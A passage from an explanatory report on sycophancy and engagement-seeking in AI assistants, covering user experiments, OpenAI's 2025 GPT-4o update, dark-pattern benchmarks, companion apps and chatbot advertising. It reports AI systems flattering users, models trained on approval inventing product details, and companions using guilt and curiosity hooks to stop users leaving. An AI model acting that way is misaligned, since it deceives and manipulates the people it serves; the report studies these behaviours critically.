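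The topic probably matters too. An assistant that is told about a quarrel hears only one side, and the most useful thing it could add is how the events looked to the other person. The affirming replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective. When the question is about a lottery or a tax bill, even a flattering assistant can supply facts the user has missed.

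Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, so moral content alone doesn't explain the contrast. However, giving a stranger part of $3 hardly tests someone's view of themselves as a good sister or a loyal friend. They acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

### Political opinions and misplaced confidence

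Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a version that validated their opinions, or a version that questioned them. Others, the control group, talked about cats and dogs.

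The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes. So in both studies, people who got advice from an ordinary assistant were on average no more extreme than they would have been without it.

Participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. The news-market model with truth-seeking readers would predict this, since those readers judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them. This is a problem for an honest rival, because new users may see its assistant as the biased one.

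The third experiment is more encouraging. To separate the effects of validation and facts, Rathje and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that used facts to argue and others one that only agreed or disagreed. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while validation made the chats enjoyable. A company might therefore be able to keep the friendly tone, present evidence on both sides, and lose few users.

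Batista and Griffiths argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that one-sided evidence can mislead even careful users. In their model, the assistant selects examples that fit what the user already believes. Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule about sets of three numbers. They think the numbers must be consecutive even numbers, but any three rising numbers will do. An assistant that offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 has given two correct examples, but neither could reveal the mistake. A user who assumes the examples are typical becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

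When Batista and Griffiths tested people on a puzzle of this kind, even GPT's default behaviour raised their confidence by an average of 5.4 points, a small effect. Confidence also rose in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and it rose more with the more sycophantic assistant, although that assistant seems to have improved accuracy by less. If users judged advice only by how sure they felt afterwards, they would have preferred the more sycophantic assistant.

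### How much flattery users want

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant. After each chat, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the same one for a later decision. For a random 1 percent of participants, one of these choices counted. The more sycophantic assistant scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, compared with an average of 65 percent across all chats. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant, but a company hoping to win users with extra flattery would need them to be in the opposite direction.

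The quality of the model mattered more than flattery. Half of the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o, and people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again. On these figures, a company has much more to gain from a better model than from adjusting how much the model flatters users.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an assistant that was blunter than usual, which Conlon and Schwardmann did not. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an objective one, the ordinary model, and mildly and strongly sycophantic ones. They instructed the objective version to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, and remain respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer on 81.9 percent of questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the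 ordinary model and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. People were less satisfied with the objective assistant than with the ordinary one (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 versus 4.26). The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. But with only about fifty people per version, the study could have missed differences as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann found.

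The table lists the comparisons in order, from the bluntest assistants to the most flattering.

| Versions compared | Study | Which did users prefer? |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning and affirming | Cheng and colleagues | Affirming |
| Objective and ordinary | Naveed and Fain | Ordinary |
| Ordinary and more sycophantic | Naveed and Fain | No significant difference |
| Ordinary and more sycophantic | Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, by a small margin |

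Users seem to want some flattery, but not much more than they already get. A company that made its assistant as blunt as the objective version would risk lower ratings, and one that made it more flattering would gain little or nothing. Competition for users would then keep flattery near its present level.

Today's models are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same sixty opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Thirty-five were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering version. Sycophancy has shown no clear upward trend since 2024. Companies may have found the level of flattery that users like, but the models could also resemble each other because companies train them similarly.

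Flattery may do harm even if its level stays stable. The affirming assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live chats approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. If ordinary assistants make people less willing to apologise, competition that keeps flattery at its current level will preserve that harm.

#### Is it the disagreement or the manner?

Users may have disliked the objective assistant's disagreement itself or the way it expressed that disagreement, and Naveed and Fain's design can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that it made no significant difference to whether people wanted to return. That suggests tone alone won't solve the problem, but they compared a warm style with a machine-like one, not tactful disagreement with blunt disagreement. A company that taught its assistant to disagree tactfully might still keep its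 users without making the assistant less accurate.

Users might still have trouble seeing the benefit of an objective assistant. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revise them using an assistant's feedback. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but their final emails were no better. Emails like these may be too easy to reveal the value of honest criticism.

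Flattery didn't make conversations longer either. In the policy discussions, people averaged 3.6 exchanges with the objective assistant and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, not a significant difference. This gives an ad-funded company little reason to think that flattery alone would keep people chatting. But the study capped each discussion at seven exchanges and paid people to take part, so it can't show how long they would chat in their own time.

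#### Would users choose differently if they knew?

None of these studies tested whether people would still choose the flattering assistant after learning that it flattered them. The results therefore combine the choices of naive users with those of sophisticated users who enjoy flattery and accept its drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that preferences may shift once users notice the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. If so, a rival could gain by exposing the sycophancy.

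Knowing that AI assistants can flatter may not be enough to change how people respond to them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who listed flattery among their concerns about AI responded to the ordinary assistant much as everyone else did.

People's preferences may also change over months of use. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support and changed how they approached their closest relationships. If friends come to seem like more effort by comparison, people may want more flattery the longer they use an assistant. But users can also get tired of flattery, and many complained in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

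### Training models to win an audience

The experiments so far measured what users want, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what a model learns when it is trained to please an audience. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products, each model wrote two sales pitches, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, with a different biography for each. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

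They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked what they wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates and news stories. The table gives the results for the second version of the training.

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against its untrained version | Misleading or false texts before training | After training |
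|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more popular and less honest. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

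The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Most posts were still accurate, and Llama's became more accurate with training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The table lists each gain with the change in honesty from the same version.

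El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 percent of the time, very close to the simulated result. But these people couldn't inspect the products. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details, which might make this kind of training less harmful.

The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou gave the simulated people only an age, income and similar facts instead of a biography, misleading sales pitches still increased by an average of 18 percent relative to the untrained models, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average.

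The experiment bears on assistants only indirectly, since the models wrote advertisements and posts instead of giving advice. It also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. In training, both pitches came from the same model, and no rival could expose a false claim or offer a lower price. A monopolist that wanted people to use its assistant more could train it the same way. Competition makes matters worse only if it pushes companies to rely more on users' approval, which is plausible, but El and Zou didn't test it.

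Companies can also limit such training. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no similar restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

The simulated customers rewarded invented details, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't reward extra flattery, possibly because flattery is easier to notice. A shopper who reads that a watch case is silicone can't tell that the model made it up, while someone who gets praise for every idea may start to take it less seriously. If that is right, a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings will stop gaining from flattery once it becomes obvious, but may keep gaining from false claims and omissions that users can't detect.

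## Engagement-seeking behaviour in deployed assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that gave users' ratings more influence over its training. The assistant became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

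OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a deployed model. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

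A scoring system can reward flattery even if nobody intended it to. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with other people's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its written rules told the model not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out.

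Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The winning version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to HH's excessive validation and set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If so, OpenAI knew about the problem but gave more weight to the usage figures.

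HH reached all users on Friday, April 25, and they began complaining immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

OpenAI probably made this correction because of public complaints rather than lost customers. Few people could have left for a rival in three days, and HH had brought users back more often in the A/B test. The correction was incomplete, because the restored version, GG, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been. OpenAI kept GG rather than returning to an earlier version because GG was better at maths, science and coding. Customers compare assistants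 on those abilities, so losing them would have hurt OpenAI commercially in a way that keeping the milder flattery did not.

HH's success with users seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't prefer extra flattery, but HH also had other changes, so flattery may explain only part of its appeal. The A/B test was short, and people may enjoy praise for a few days before it annoys them.

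### Return rates as a target

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Return rate is a better target than time spent, because targeting time spent rewards the addictive design in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Under return rate, someone who gets a train time in ten seconds and comes back the next day counts as a success. But HH also did well on this measure, which doesn't distinguish the café owner who returns for more praise from the traveller who returns for another correct train time. OpenAI said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

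The pressure to raise usage grew as rivals caught up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

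According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Altman declared a "code red" in December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on a public leaderboard. He called for "better use of user signals", which included the choices people made when ChatGPT showed them two answers side by side, as it did millions of times a day. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on these choices, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model described the resulting increase in daily users as a "wow" bump.

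Early versions of GPT-4o trained this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers. In his memo, Altman named topping LM Arena as a use for the signals. This is the most direct evidence so far that competition pushes a company to rely more on users' approval, a step that El and Zou did not test.

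It doesn't show that the push made later models more flattering. Altman thought OpenAI had fixed the worst effects of the earlier training, and the company says it balances user feedback with expert review and safety tests. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend in sycophancy.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman soon announced, in a post quoted by Willison, that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did so. Customer pressure again worked quickly, but this time it brought back a more flattering model.

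In September OpenAI also began testing a system that passes individual sensitive or emotional messages to a more careful model, according to a statement from Turley that Willison quotes. Subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, but it would no longer answer some of the messages where flattery could do the most harm.

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may be several times higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users. The percentage also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in twelve paid then, as now, about 1.2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.

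Protesters organised under the name #keep4o, and their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI went ahead, but it kept the model in its API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so other companies could still build products with it.

The complaints of August 2025 had more effect. OpenAI says that feedback from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the warmth. This could be a good compromise if a friendly style changes only the tone, but if it also makes the model agree with users more, those who ask for warmth will get worse advice without having chosen it.

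### What tests of manipulative design can show

"Dark patterns" are design features that steer people into acting against their own interests, such as a hard-to-find cancel button. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models for six such patterns. They wrote prompts intended to provoke each pattern, used language models to generate more, and sent all 660 to each model. Three of the tested models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also judged the 9,240 replies.

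The judges found a dark pattern in 48 percent of replies. The category closest to engagement-seeking covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. These attempts appeared in 77 percent of replies to prompts designed to elicit them. The rate ranged from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy appeared in only 13 percent.

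These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet such behaviour, because the prompts were meant to provoke it. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add in their own products, and all the models are now old. The comparison between companies is more useful. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, and Anthropic's had the lowest averages, between 30 and 36 percent. This suggests that a company's training choices matter, although similar training data could also explain the resemblance.

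The benchmark also measured whether a model favoured its own company's products. GPT-4 did so in 64 percent of the relevant replies and Mistral 7B in 1 percent. Such a bias could weaken competition directly, because people may ask their current assistant whether a rival assistant is better.

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) selected 37 dark patterns that researchers had described in other technologies and that could apply to chatbots, then looked for examples. ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a follow-up question or a suggested next step. ChatGPT has also ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Joshi and colleagues compare these endings to the endless scrolling of social media, but accept that some follow-ups are helpful.

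They also criticise a pop-up that OpenAI introduced to protect users. During long sessions, ChatGPT asks whether it is a good time for a break. In the version they examined, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the other choice, "This was helpful", is plain text that doesn't clearly offer a way to leave. The pop-up could still help people who only needed a reminder of the time. OpenAI could test this by counting how many users stop within a minute of seeing each design.

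Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns are common and shape how people use all the major chatbots (*New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*). The study's examples show that such patterns exist in several products, but they can't establish how common the patterns are. The study also doesn't show whether the patterns keep people chatting.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

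Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an invented character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and read the replies.

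| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, the average was 37.4 percent. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its result shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way. Its business model may help explain the difference, since it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. Advertising alone doesn't explain it, because Chai carried ads but had a much lower rate than Replika, which was ad-free.

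De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye message and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
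|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Promises "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people chatting by making them curious, and it was as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed partly out of politeness.

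De Freitas and colleagues' best-known figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but from a baseline close to zero. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to delay than people who needed to leave.

The clingy and threatening replies made people want to quit (last column of the table), so an app that used them would risk losing customers to a politer rival. The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and didn't raise their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Competition may therefore discourage clingy and threatening replies without removing the most effective tactic.

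### Do general assistants differ from companions?

ChatGPT's teasers and the promise of "one more thing" both hold back information to make the user curious, but ChatGPT adds its teasers to ordinary answers, before the user has tried to leave. De Freitas and colleagues left general assistants out of their study, so it can't show whether the teasers are as effective as that promise.

People also use general assistants as companions. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people.

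In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that using the humanlike voice made no difference. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, suggests that risk depends heavily on the topic. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest on whether the replies could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions.

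The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' beliefs, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were the target of a government plot. This appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. It happened most often through flattering agreement and rarely through outright invention.

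Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. A company that judged its assistant by an average over all conversations could easily miss a problem concentrated in personal advice.

Most of these figures describe the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations. They think the true rate is higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. A model produced the ratings, but more than 95 percent of them were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

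In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the ones with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI had added a signal of the same kind as these ratings in April 2025. The finding comes from another company's assistant, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to ChatGPT.

In the same feedback data, potentially harmful conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released new models around that time, but Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked there, don't claim the models caused the increase. People may have begun to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

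### Lawsuits, laws and investigations

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death in April. After they sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A user comparing assistants over a few short chats would have been unlikely to discover this.

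Companies may also face lawsuits more readily for crude tactics than for effective ones. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how much a company deserved to be sued for each of several assistant replies to a user's goodbye. On a scale from 0 to 100, pretending to grab the user's arm scored 37, while promising "one more thing" scored 17, the same as a neutral farewell.

Lawmakers have started with disclosure and the protection of children. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. These reminders come too late to counter tactics that work within minutes. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable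 rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Either would be hard to show for 82 extra seconds of chat. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about American consumer law. It focuses on practices that get people to hand over something of value, such as money or data, so it may not cover psychological harm that builds up gradually.

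In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, which can inform later enforcement, and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

A year later the agency opened a consumer-protection investigation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the investigation may not cover engagement-seeking. If it does, the most useful evidence would be internal test results like those for HH, which show how a change in training affected return rates. Users and rivals can't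 see such results.

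## What happened when a rival campaigned against ads in chatbots

In February 2026 Anthropic spent millions of dollars on Super Bowl commercials attacking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude gained users afterwards, but ChatGPT's ad business still grew quickly.

### The campaign

Competition had already delayed ChatGPT's ads once. When Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, he paused all work on advertising, according to PPC Land. On January 16, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads on the Free and Go plans in the United States. The company promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT said. It also said it would not optimise for time spent and would always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.

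Anthropic launched its campaign on February 4, four days before the Super Bowl. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that the commercials had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Violation", and all ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." They made fun of a chatbot that slips ads into its answers, but didn't name OpenAI.

Alongside the commercials, Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think*, which promised to keep Claude free of ads and of product placements that users hadn't asked for. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look for the cause, perhaps stress or bad habits, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads separate from the answers would reward a company for making people chat longer and return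 more often.

Altman called the commercials "funny" but "clearly dishonest". He had a point, since OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of the answers. But Anthropic's written argument was about the incentives ads create, which labelling them doesn't remove. Altman also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and that OpenAI needed to reach billions of people who can't pay. Claude also has a free plan, though Anthropic has to fund it without ad income.

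The campaign tests only part of the theory of hidden costs. OpenAI had announced its ads 19 days earlier, so Anthropic had no secret to reveal. The campaign could only make more people aware of the ads and lead them to wonder whether advertisers would influence the chatbot's answers.

### How users responded

EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* gives changes in daily users after the game, based on estimates from the bank BNP Paribas that CNBC reported. In *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, Ariel compares downloads in the week of February 8–14 with those of January 12–18, using estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures.

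| App | Change in daily users | Change in downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +11% | +211% |
| ChatGPT | +2.7% | −2% |
| Gemini | +1.4% | −12% |
| Grok | Not given | −15% |
| Perplexity | Not given | −18% |

Claude's percentage increase looks large partly because it started with few users. Its 11 percent increase would represent as many people as ChatGPT's 2.7 percent only if Claude had about a quarter of ChatGPT's daily users, and it almost certainly had far fewer. Claude's app had about 1.2 million downloads a month through most of 2025, while ChatGPT's had 56 million in January 2026.

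Claude probably didn't take most of its new users from ChatGPT. On Ariel's figures, Claude had roughly 130,000 more downloads a day than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's 2 percent fall was about 36,000 downloads a day. Even if everyone behind that fall chose Claude instead, they would account for only about a quarter of Claude's gain. Downloads don't show whether existing users left ChatGPT, but its number of daily users rose after the game.

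It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the attack on ads. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, the week before the game, though OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex at about the same time. Claude's downloads began rising in early February, when Anthropic was already teasing the commercials online, so the timing doesn't show how much the new model and the commercials each contributed. Any Super Bowl commercial might also have helped a company that most people had never heard of. A better test would have compared these commercials with ones that praised Claude without mentioning ads.

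Claude's downloads reached about 225,000 a day on February 17 and stayed above 200,000 for at least a few days. OpenAI then signed a Pentagon contract that Anthropic had rejected, and users began spreading the message "Cancel ChatGPT", which made the campaign's lasting effect impossible to measure. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that Claude had passed ChatGPT to take first place in Apple's App Store. The Pentagon dispute probably moved more people between the two assistants than the commercials did.

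### The growth of ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI began showing ads on February 9, the day after the game. It charged advertisers $60 per thousand views and required them to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. Within six weeks, it had more than 600 advertisers and annualized ad revenue of more than $100 million, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool for smaller businesses, and by August 31 annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion.

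More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number in late August at 20,000. The October figure includes everyone who has ever run a campaign, so the number of current advertisers may be lower.

ChatGPT's audience grew too, from more than 800 million users at the time of the Super Bowl to 1.2 billion a week in October. It might have grown faster without ads, but there is no sign that large numbers of users left. In March OpenAI said that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it chose those measures itself and gave no figures.

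#### Why so few people left

People can dislike ads and still put up with them. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of American adults agreed that ads make them trust AI search results less. But in a poll of 409 users by the research firm Forrester, taken over the Super Bowl weekend, 83 percent said they would keep using free plans that had ads, and only 6 percent said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that the sample doesn't represent the populations of the three countries it covered.

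These people needn't be naive. In the survey of privacy preferences discussed earlier, the average participant valued an assistant without sponsored answers at $6.46 a month. ChatGPT's cheapest plan without ads costs $20 a month, so someone who wanted only to avoid ads would do better to stay on the free plan and ignore the ads.

This partly fits the curse of debiasing, in which informed hotel guests stay with Hilton because they can avoid its extras. A ChatGPT user who understands the ads can avoid most of their cost by not clicking. But unlike the honest hotel, Anthropic gained from its campaign, perhaps because the publicity brought in people who weren't using any assistant. The price-floor model correctly predicts that a small company is the most likely to speak up. It also predicts that competition will remove a hidden charge once it is exposed. That didn't happen here, but the ads were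 labelled, so they were never hidden in that sense.

The campaign doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's terms much either. Before Anthropic attacked it, the company had already promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and offer an ad-free paid plan. When ads began on February 9, free users got a new option to turn them off in return for fewer messages. OpenAI may have added this because of the criticism, but it had only five days to do so, and it had already suggested in January that there would be more than one way to avoid ads.

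### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads that match. A language model trained for this job also interprets the chat and suggests ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system tracks what the user wants across several messages before it runs an auction.

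The auction weighs both relevance and price, and the winner pays a price set by the runner-up, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Suppose a user asks for a recipe. A meal-kit company bids $2 per click and its ad gets a relevance score of 0.9, while a restaurant chain bids $3 and its ad gets 0.5. A standard auction of this kind ranks ads by bid times relevance, so the meal kit wins by 1.8 to 1.5. It pays $1.67 per click, just enough to match the restaurant's score. A system that understands the chat better can therefore sell more useful ads at better prices.

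If the system works as OpenAI describes, the model that writes the recipe doesn't need information about who is advertising. This protects the answer from a particular advertiser's influence, but a company could still train its assistant to steer conversations towards shopping in general, which is closer to what Anthropic warned about.

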